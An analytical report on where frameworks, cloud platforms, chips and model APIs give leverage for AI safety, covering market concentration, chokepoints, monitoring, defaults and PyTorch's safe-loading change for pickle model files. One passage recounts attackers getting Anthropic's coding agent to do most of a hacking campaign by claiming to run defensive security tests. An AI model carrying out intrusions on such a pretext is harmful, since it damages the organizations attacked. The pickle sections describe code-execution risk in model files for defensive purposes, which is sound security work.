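# Machine-learning frameworks, cloud platforms and model APIs as leverage points for AI safety

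## The layers of AI software and who controls them

Nearly all modern AI systems depend on layers of software and hardware that include machine-learning frameworks, cloud platforms and model APIs. A framework is a software library that programmers use to write, train and load models. PyTorch and JAX are two of the main ones. A cloud platform rents out computers, and a firm that rents out hardware for training or running models is called a compute provider. A model API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines. These layers, the chips beneath them and the tools in between make up what engineers call the stack.

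A few organizations run most of each layer of the AI software stack. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have therefore looked for leverage points in the stack, where one actor's decision changes what many others can do or how much of their activity anyone can see. Judging whether a layer is a leverage point requires some knowledge of who can change its software, who can see the activity there and who can refuse service.

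*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts participants in AI supply chains into six roles, including infrastructure providers, model providers and intermediaries, and points out that one firm may fill several. Google, for example, works at more than one layer: it designs chips, rents them out, maintains the frameworks JAX and TensorFlow, trains the Gemini models and sells access to them.

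### A training job

A start-up training a language model might write it in PyTorch as a series of mathematical operations on large arrays of numbers. During training, PyTorch repeatedly calculates how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors, then applies the change. Few teams design a model from scratch, and many borrow a ready-made design from Transformers, a library that the company Hugging Face maintains on top of PyTorch. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the library covers more than 400 model architectures, and users install it over 3 million times a day.

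PyTorch's maintainers decide what goes into the next release, including the default settings, but the start-up can alter its own copy however it likes. The maintainers cannot monitor the job, because PyTorch runs on the user's machine and, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is PyTorch?* notes, the framework itself transmits no data to Meta, which created it, or to the foundation that now houses it. They also cannot refuse service, because the start-up has no account for them to close.

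The next layer is the compiler, which turns the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who studied open-source machine-learning software at MIT, describe a chain of dependencies in which the framework relies on a compiler, the compiler on an intermediate representation (a common format for describing the operations), and that format on the hardware. PyTorch has its own compiler, and JAX uses one called XLA, which began at Google. Both are open source, so, much as with the framework, the start-up can read and change the code, and the suppliers don't see how it is used.

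On an Nvidia chip, the compiled program then calls libraries from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, for common operations such as multiplying matrices. The next layer down is the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the chip. Nvidia writes this software and releases some of the most important libraries only in compiled form, without the source code, so outsiders cannot easily change them. Nvidia also decides which chips each new version supports. But the libraries and driver run on the customer's computers, and installing them does not show Nvidia what the customer is training.

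The start-up probably owns few of these chips. It rents a cluster, thousands of chips wired together, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or a specialist such as CoreWeave. The provider owns the machines and manages the software that divides them among customers. It knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and it can close the account in the middle of a run. How much it can learn about the contents of the job depends on how the customer and the provider set up the machines.

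Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Many developers save weights in a format called Safetensors, which became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026. The start-up can keep the file private, offer the model through an API, or upload the weights to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, and by its count the community has contributed more than 750,000 sets of saved weights that work with Transformers. A hub's operator can track downloads and remove a model from the site, but it can't delete copies that people have already made.

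### A request to a model

In the second event, which takes seconds, a hospital's software sends the text of a letter to Claude, the AI developer Anthropic's model family, for a summary.

In the direct case, the hospital has an account with Anthropic. Its software sends the letter over the internet with a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Anthropic's servers check the key, run the text through the model and return the summary. Anthropic bills the hospital by the amount of text. The lab holds all three powers. It can replace the model, adjust its instructions or add a filter without the hospital installing anything. Its systems handle the letter in readable form because the model has to process it, though a contract may limit what the lab stores and which employees may see it. The lab can also reject the request or revoke the key. A compute provider may host the lab's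 servers and could, in principle, refuse to serve the lab.

The hospital could also reach Claude through a reseller. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers to AWS customers, and Microsoft and Google run comparable services. The hospital then gets its account, key and bill from the cloud firm, which decides which versions of the lab's model to offer and may add its own filters. The cloud firm knows who the customer is and how much it uses, but whether the lab learns the customer's name or receives the text of the letter depends on the arrangement between the two companies. The cloud firm can cut the hospital off by closing its account, and the lab can do so by withdrawing its model from the service.

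This second route is common. Futurum Group's *Can PyTorch Foundation's Multi-Project Strategy Reinvent Open Source AI?* cites a survey of 736 organizations in which 63.9% deployed AI on managed cloud platforms such as Bedrock. The survey counts organizations, so it does not measure the share of all requests that take this route.

### Copies and services, code and weights

Throughout the stack, suppliers can provide software as a distributed copy or as a hosted service. Users of a distributed copy, such as PyTorch, hold the software and can run or alter it without the supplier. The supplier runs a hosted service, such as the Claude API, so every use passes through the supplier. A change to a hosted service reaches everyone at once, but a change to a distributed copy reaches only the users who install the new version, and a team that dislikes the change can stay on the old version for years.

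Anyone who has a model's weights can run it at home, or put it on a server and charge for access. The Transformers library includes a server program that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's service can use a model on the user's own machine. Because anyone may imitate the interface, whether a service is hosted depends on who runs the machine behind it.

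Open-source code and open weights give the recipient different things, though people often call both "open". Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* defines open-source software as free to access, use and change without restrictions. A programmer can read PyTorch's code, find the part that does something unwanted and rewrite it. Open weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, published for download. The recipient can run the model and train it further, but cannot read its billions of numbers as a programmer reads code. A developer may also publish weights while keeping the training data and training code private, and may attach a license that forbids some uses.

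Developers can rely on open-source code at nearly every step of training a model whose weights they keep secret. Most users of an open-weight model can end up reaching it through a hosted service. Some groups release more than the weights. Hopkins and colleagues name EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as providers that release complete models for public use.

### How the frameworks came to be free

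Large companies built the main frameworks for their own researchers and then released them for free. Google made TensorFlow open source in 2015, and Meta, then called Facebook, created PyTorch in 2016. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who drew on 23 interviews and several case studies, found three business motives for releasing frameworks: it helps a company recruit, gives it indirect control over the direction of the field, and raises the value of its existing assets, for example by increasing demand for its cloud. The companies' own employees still did much of the development. In 2021 Brookings observed that Google employees made up the overwhelming majority of TensorFlow's most prolific contributors, and that almost all of PyTorch's core developers worked at Facebook. In 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch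 vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) describes PyTorch's contributors since then as a broad group, while Google still drives most of the work on TensorFlow. Meta still contributes to PyTorch, and Futurum Group's *PyTorch Grows Up* credits it with recent work on Dynamo, a component of PyTorch's compiler. The foundation has also taken in other widely used tools, such as vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently, and DeepSpeed and Ray, which spread work over many machines.

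### How concentrated each layer is

In 2016 several frameworks had large shares of the field. By 2022 Western practitioners had settled on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and everyone whom Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed used at least one of the three. Several had left TensorFlow because they found its way of specifying a model counterintuitive; TensorFlow later copied PyTorch's style. A 2025 Meta text, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, puts PyTorch's share at 63% of "training models" and 70% of AI research implementations. The first figure comes from the PyTorch project's own 2024 review, and neither is a full count. In June 2022, the website Papers with Code found that PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public code accompanying research papers, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%. That count excludes companies' private code, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought it understated the use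 of JAX, which Google's DeepMind had publicly adopted.

In a 2023 survey of software developers by the website Stack Overflow, TensorFlow was still slightly ahead of PyTorch, at 8.41% of respondents against 7.89%. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) counted the libraries imported in users' code on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and found that PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow there since late 2023. The trend favors PyTorch, and in December 2025 Hugging Face announced that its Transformers library would drop TensorFlow and Flax, a library built on JAX, and keep PyTorch as its only backend. The company is still working with partners to keep its models compatible with JAX.

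Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. A ranking on the data-graphics site Voronoi, which covers only chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia about 65.5%. Google's share works out at about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had 5% or less each. Chip makers' shares depend heavily on the unit used, and both estimates use "H100-equivalents". They divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that actual performance can differ from these specifications, and it leaves out smaller makers.

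Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business article about challenges to Nvidia's dominance, gives the company a much higher share, about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, but does not state the basis for the figure. If the figure measures revenue, or leaves out chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, it need not conflict with the lower estimate. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $25,000. It puts Google's cost for a TPU v6e, one of Google's own chips, at a little over $4,000, and rates that chip's computing power at about 93% of an H100's. Nvidia's share therefore looks larger when measured by revenue than by computing power.

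Google's chips are also spreading beyond Google. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, delivered them in high volume to Anthropic as well as Google in the quarter it covers. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments had reached 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also estimates that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so Google's share of shipments may have barely changed.

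Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. AWS received 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is slightly below the 63% that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave for a year earlier. These figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI. Ownership of AI chips is a more relevant measure, and it is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google holding the most. That total includes chips the five companies use for their own products, so it is not a share of the rental market.

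Synergy's ranking is only a rough guide to who controls model APIs. Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time in 2026 with 2% of cloud infrastructure spending, and OpenAI had around 1%. Those are shares of the whole cloud market, not of spending on models, and they probably miss much of what the labs sell through resellers, because those customers pay the cloud firm. Hopkins and colleagues give no figure for this layer, but judge that a handful of well-resourced organizations dominate the creation of the most advanced models.

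## What makes a layer a leverage point

A firm with a large market share cannot always prevent harm. PyTorch is the leading framework, but its maintainers cannot stop anyone from using it. Anthropic has a small share of cloud spending, yet it can cut off any of its API customers immediately.

Work on computer chips offers a starting point for explaining the difference. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give four reasons why governments can regulate AI through computing power. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can withhold them. Officials can count them and measure their speed. And very few companies can make them. Software is much easier to copy and hide, so for the rest of the stack it also matters where the activity takes place and what the operator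 can learn about it. A layer is a leverage point for safety to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Coverage: much of the activity that could cause harm passes through the layer.
2. Detection: the operator can tell harmful activity from harmless activity.
3. Response: the operator can act on what it sees, for example by refusing a request or closing an account.
4. Low substitution: people whom the operator refuses cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere.
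5. Reason and authority: the operator has a motive to act and the legal power to do so.

All five are matters of degree, but a layer that does well on four can still be nearly useless if it does badly on the other.

### How each condition can fail

A layer's coverage fails when the harmful activity happens outside it. European law places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a cloud firm could in principle spot such a job because it needs a huge cluster. But Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which outperforms people at predicting how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A specialized model with dangerous abilities might need as little computation, and a laboratory could train it on its own chips rather than a cloud firm's.

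An espionage campaign in 2025 shows how detection can fail. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic ran the model and could close the accounts, but the hackers had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and real security testers make much the same requests. Anthropic did detect the campaign, but late, in September 2025.

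A supplier may also learn of misuse and be unable to stop it. Meta's license for its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, forbids using their output to train other language models. If Meta found a company doing this, it could sue, but it couldn't switch off the company's copy. Foster (2025) notes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that open licenses are fairly weak as contracts because suppliers mostly enforce them after a breach.

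In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the shutdown at 18 days. Critics doubted that the order achieved much. According to the newsletter *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, signatories opposing the restriction claimed that people could get similar capabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. They may have overstated how good the substitutes were. When British and American government testers assessed a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July, it was still well behind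 the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

An operator can lack reason and authority even when it has everything else. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the example of SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. No government forced SWIFT to share its data until after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Treasury concluded that it could legally do so. SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia, complied.

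Refusing customers costs companies revenue, so they often have a commercial reason to do nothing, but the law can change that. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold third parties, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud, liable for misconduct they could have prevented. Proposals to make compute providers check their customers on a regulator's behalf rest on similar reasoning.

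A government's authority over AI services is still uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis for the June order plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the more basic question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

### Why market share is a poor guide

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

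Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers of the AI supply chain on this index. Use of leading models scored about 1,150 and cloud infrastructure scored 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips scored about 10,000, because only one company makes them. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and its customers probably switch between models more readily than most users do.

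Frameworks would look much more powerful than clouds or model APIs if measured by market concentration. PyTorch's reported 63% share of model training would by itself add almost 4,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, yet its maintainers have almost no control over those users.

A supplier's leverage depends on how much users lose when it refuses to serve them. Akimitsu warns that concentration does not measure market power, and that the index is informative only if the market is defined to include easy substitutes and exclude hard ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites a related point from the OECD that overall market shares can understate dependence on a particular input that is hard to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that adopting a rival chip, for example,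 may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

The alternatives also have to be independent of each other. A second chip designer adds little security if both designers rely on the same factory. Similarly, buying Claude through a second cloud firm does not protect a hospital if Anthropic withdraws the model.

Market power usually means the power to raise prices, which can differ from the power to refuse to sell. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise would hardly matter to chip buyers, but losing the supply altogether would stop production.

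### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of power, which they call weaponized interdependence. They describe the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are banks, companies or computers. New members tend to join where many others already are, because a payment system or social network becomes more useful as more people use it. A few nodes therefore become hubs that carry much of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal or physical control over one can use it against others.

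A state can use a network hub as leverage in two ways. It can collect information from whatever passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. Or it can keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub, as well as suitable laws and agencies.

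Governments have used SWIFT in both ways. The United States collected data from it after 2001, and in 2012 the European Union, under US pressure, required it to disconnect Iranian banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the negotiations over its nuclear program.

On the internet, by contrast, the United States watched but mostly did not cut anyone off. It obtained data from technology companies through a program called PRISM and tapped cables that carry much of the world's traffic. But it had few legal tools to make those companies exclude others, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

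Farrell and Newman distinguish these effects from the power of a large country to close its own market. If the United States and Europe had only been able to cut Iran off from their own banks, Iran could have turned to banks elsewhere. Because SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, disconnection also hampered Iran's dealings with the rest of the world. Their theory is about states, but Drezner's definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) applies to any actor that exploits its position in a network, so it could include an AI lab or a cloud firm.

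The theory fits hosted AI services fairly well. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint, though they add that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them. A hospital that moves from Claude to Google's Gemini doesn't lose contact with anyone, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT loses an easy connection to thousands of other banks. The hospital does have to adapt and retest its software, but it depends on Claude only while the other models are worse or the move is too expensive.

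Cloud computing also has more than one center. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) extends the theory to a world with both American and Chinese cloud data centers. If one side refuses a customer, that customer may be able to go to the other.

Detection is also harder with AI than with payments. To disconnect Iranian banks, SWIFT needed a list of their names. An AI lab often has to judge the request itself, and the same question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from the engineer trying to fix it.

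Frameworks fit the theory badly. They benefit from network effects, because tutorials, ready-made models and colleagues' code all assume that a programmer uses PyTorch, but the work done with them does not pass through a hub where anyone could watch or block it. Linux is a similar case. In October 2024, the project that maintains the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system excluded Russian maintainers because of US sanctions law, as The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025) recounts. The maintainers lost their official role, but people in Russia could still download, run and alter Linux. The law is also unclear, and according to the Linux Foundation's *Key Points for Developers*, the US Treasury's sanctions office has not issued clear guidance on open-source software.

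Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman expect governments that fear being cut off to leave the network or build their own. After the United States barred the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Sometimes the possibility of being cut off is enough to prompt governments to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS satellite navigation in a crisis, and that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A safety measure that depends on a chokepoint could become less effective in the same way, especially if governments also use the chokepoint in trade disputes.

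### Monitoring, defaults and access controls

An operator can influence safety in three main ways, and each depends on different conditions.

In usage monitoring, the operator checks its customers' activity for signs of harm. How much it can see varies by layer. A lab can examine the text of requests, but according to Heim and colleagues, a data center operator can usually see only things like the number and type of chips in use, when they run and how much internet traffic they exchange. That may be enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, because a service with many users needs constant traffic, while a training job usually reads data stored nearby. The operator can't tell from this what the model is for. Monitoring prevents harm only if someone responds, whether that is the operator, the police or another company.

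A default is the setting that applies when the user doesn't choose one. For example, a framework might refuse to run code hidden in a downloaded model file unless the user turns that protection off. The supplier doesn't need to see what users are doing or be able to refuse them, so defaults work even for software that people run on their own machines. Foster observes that free software can embed rules and norms that shape what people build with it, even though nobody pays for it. Farrell and Newman's two effects leave out this kind of influence, which is the main kind that a framework's maintainers have. But defaults mostly prevent accidents, because someone who wants the harmful behavior can change the setting.

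Access controls determine who may use a service. One example is a know-your-customer check, in which a company verifies a customer's identity before serving them. The company then has to judge people rather than every request, which is easier when the danger comes from known groups. However, an approved customer can still misuse the service, and a strict rule shuts out many people who would do no harm. The June 2026 order was an access control based on nationality. Two weeks later, the government exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos.

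Operators can combine these measures. A lab may open its ordinary models to almost anyone and monitor their use, but require proof of identity for a model that is better at hacking.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how the conditions interact. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. For monitoring and access controls:

share of harm prevented = c × d × r × (1 − s)

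Coverage, c, is the share of the potential harm that comes from activity passing through the layer. Detection, d, is the share of that harm that the operator recognizes. Response, r, is the share of the recognized harm that the operator stops at its own layer. Substitution, s, is the share of the stopped harm that happens anyway because people move to another supplier or tool. Reason and authority are not separate variables, but an operator without them will not act, so r is zero.

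Suppose c is 0.7, d is 0.5 and r is 0.9. Of every 100 units of potential harm, 70 pass through the layer, and the operator recognizes 35 and stops 31.5. If s is 0.6, 18.9 of the stopped units happen elsewhere instead, so the operator prevents only about 13% of the total. If s is 0.1, it prevents about 28%.

Better monitoring could not easily make up that difference. When s is 0.6, even perfect detection and response would prevent only 28%, the same as an operator prevents with 50% detection when s is 0.1. A lab whose customers can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere may therefore gain more from persuading other labs to refuse the same people than from improving its own filters.

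For defaults, the formula is shorter:

share of harm prevented = coverage × share of users who keep the default

If coverage is 0.7 and 90% of users keep the default setting, the default prevents 63% of the harm, assuming it fully prevents the harm for everyone who keeps it. The 90% figure might be realistic for accidents. For deliberate misuse, the relevant figure is the share of people intending harm who keep the default. If only 5% of them do, it prevents 3.5% of the harm.

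Coverage differs from market share in both formulas. A firm with 60% of all customers might have only 10% of the dangerous ones, particularly if the dangerous customers know that the firm monitors its service and its competitors do not.

The model also leaves out delay. If a blocked attacker needs three months to set up another system, the formula counts the attack as fully substituted, although its targets may have used the time to repair their software. The model omits deterrence of people who never try because they expect to be caught. It treats substitution as fixed, although repeated refusals may encourage others to build alternatives. It also leaves out harm to legitimate users. An operator can raise d to 1 by refusing everyone, as Anthropic in effect did in June 2026, and the formula would count that as an improvement.

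Differences in skill can make the averages misleading. Suppose that skilled and unskilled people each account for half of the potential harm. The operator recognizes 20% of the skilled group's activity and 80% of the unskilled group's. When it stops them, skilled people still do 90% of the harm elsewhere, and unskilled people do 30%. The averages are still 0.5 for detection and 0.6 for substitution, which earlier gave 13% of harm prevented. Calculated separately, the figures for the two groups show that the operator prevents about 18% of all harm, including 35% of the harm from unskilled people but only about 1% of the harm from skilled people.

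## Defaults in training frameworks

The maintainers of a free framework cannot monitor its users or turn them away, but they choose which functions the next release contains, which chips it supports, the advice in its error messages and what it does when a user leaves a setting alone. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list defaults among the ways a company that funds a framework gains indirect control over the field. Because the field has standardized on a few tools, a new default in one of them can affect much of the field without anyone asking for the change.

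PyTorch's function for loading saved models, torch.load, is a good test of what a default can do. For years, it ran any code hidden in a model file. The maintainers changed the default in version 2.6. Several research groups have measured which file formats people use and how they respond when a safety setting blocks what they are trying to do.

### How a model file can run code

PyTorch saves models with Python's built-in pickle module, which can store almost any Python object. A pickle file contains a list of instructions, and when someone loads the file, a simple interpreter inside Python runs them to produce the object. Most of the instructions build ordinary data such as numbers and lists, but one kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments that the file supplies.

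These instructions have a legitimate purpose. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. When the library saves a model, it writes into the pickle file the name of the function that reads those weights. When the file is loaded, Python calls that function to retrieve the weights. But pickle does not check which function the file names, so an attacker can name one that passes commands to the operating system. The commands run as soon as the victim loads the file. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

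People have warned about this weakness since at least 2011. It mattered more once researchers, who had mostly loaded files that they or their colleagues had made, began downloading models from strangers.

### The switch in version 2.6

In 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a second way to load files, the weights-only loader. It still reads pickle, but it imports and calls only the functions and classes on a short approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild arrays of numbers, and raises an error if a file uses any others. Developers commonly save just a model's weights, as a table that pairs each parameter's name with its array, and these files load as before.

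At first, users had to request this loader by setting weights_only to True. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned them that the default would change, and since version 2.6 torch.load has used the safe loader unless the user sets weights_only to False. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained the switch and cited a recent attack at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An intern there had sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by planting code in checkpoints, the files that record a model's state during training.

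The switch broke some existing programs. Files that contain a whole model object, instead of only its weights, now fail to load unless the user turns the protection off. For less common contents, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, the user can approve individual classes, and the error message includes instructions. PyTorch also pointed programmers to a tool that finds the places in their code where they had never chosen a setting. According to PyTorch's documentation, the new default does not apply if the programmer has told torch.load to use a different pickle module.

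The safe loader has had security flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software flaws, describes a critical one that let a model file run commands even in weights-only mode. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, so users who had turned the safe mode on early had less protection than they thought. Version 2.6 fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, in all versions before 2.10, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code.

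Updating PyTorch removes both flaws, but many people do not update. Debian is a widely used version of Linux, and its page on the second flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists its packaged copies of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable. The 1.13.1 package also predates the new default, so its users still have to request the safe loader.

### How much pickle is still in use

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They included only repositories (the folders that store a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last count, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle file. Users downloaded repositories with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month. Many of these repositories also offered the same model in a safer format, but 4,553 had only pickle.

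The researchers then estimated how often the safe loader would reject existing models. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, used a tool that lists the functions a file would call without running it, and compared the results with PyTorch's approved list. They could analyze 1,426 of the repositories, and 219 of those (15.4%) held at least one model that the safe loader rejects. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the previous month.

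A rejected file is usually harmless. All the rejections came from 36 unapproved functions and classes, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch's maintainers keep the list of approved ones short because each addition gives attackers more code to exploit, but a short list also gives honest users a reason to turn the protection off.

A separate list of approved functions for each machine-learning library could ease that conflict. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones and blocked all the malicious ones. PyTorch's loader opened 22% fewer of the harmless models. The harmless models that PickleBall rejected included most of those from YOLO, a popular family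 of image-recognition systems.

Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Most new projects probably choose other formats, while the old files stay online and in use. The earlier figure of 44.9% included old repositories, so the two figures do not show that pickle's share fell that far in a year. Some large developers still publish new pickle files, and the most popular one that *DITTO* found, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

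Few of these files seem to be attacks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a system that monitored 77,974 models from Hugging Face as they ran and flagged 23 as suspicious, about 3 in every 10,000. The test left out models that needed additional software to run, so it may have missed some attacks. Even so, most users of the safe loader would probably never have encountered one. The protection is still worth having because one malicious file can compromise a company's whole network, and using the safe loader doesn't inconvenience most people.

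### Safetensors

Even with a safer default for loading, people still exchange files that can contain code. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format that cannot contain code. A safetensors file has a header listing the name and data type of each array, followed by the numbers themselves, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Because it stores only weights, the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else.

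Hugging Face also built a tool that converts a PyTorch file to safetensors and sends the repository's owner a request to add the new copy, which the owner only has to accept. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) tracked 43,596 of these requests in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. Owners had accepted 13.9% of them, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff.

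Some owners had innocent reasons for not responding. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received unsolicited requests, and some had probably abandoned the repository. Only 27 requests had two or more comments from human developers, too few to say much about motives. In those discussions, developers mainly wanted to check that the converted file worked. Some reported corrupted files or models that performed worse after conversion, and one cared about safetensors mostly because it loads faster.

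The same researchers also examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and whose owners had last changed them in 2024. Of the changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from owners accepting an automatic conversion rather than doing the work themselves. Of the repositories that adopted the format, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file, so programs can still load it.

Inertia thus worked against Hugging Face's requests, because each conversion needed a decision from an owner who might not be paying attention. It helped PyTorch's switch, because the new torch.load default applied to anyone who upgraded unless they acted to avoid it.

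The two projects are now moving closer together. According to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), from Hugging Face, safetensors has become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, and the company's engineers are working with the PyTorch team on potentially using the format to save models in PyTorch. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), two Hugging Face staff members call the move a step toward "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". If PyTorch saved models as safetensors by default, it would fill a gap in the 2.6 change, which made loading safer but left pickle as the format for saving. New models would then be safe to share even if their creators had never thought about security.

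### When a default gets in the way

A safe default protects only the people who keep it, and sometimes another programmer turns it off for them. Flair, a library for analyzing text, produces models that call functions outside PyTorch's approved list, so its maintainers turn off the safe loader inside Flair's own loading function. Kellas and colleagues point to one harmless Flair model with more than a million downloads. Everyone who loads it in the recommended way loses PyTorch's protection, probably without noticing.

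People who load files without the safe loader have to rely on scanners, programs that inspect model files for signs of an attack. Hugging Face runs several. Qin and colleagues found that one of them, PickleScan, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and users who see so many false alarms may learn to ignore them. Scanners also miss attacks. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded their own test attacks to Hugging Face with its permission. Two of them received the label "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported their format.

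The safe loader can also shift the danger to the code that defines the model, which the weights need in order to run and which a user may download from the same stranger. Hugging Face's Transformers library won't run code from a model's repository unless the user turns on a separate setting, trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The study also examined some 600 online discussions about settings of this kind. Many developers believed that the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others avoided turning it on by copying the repository, editing the files by hand or altering the library.

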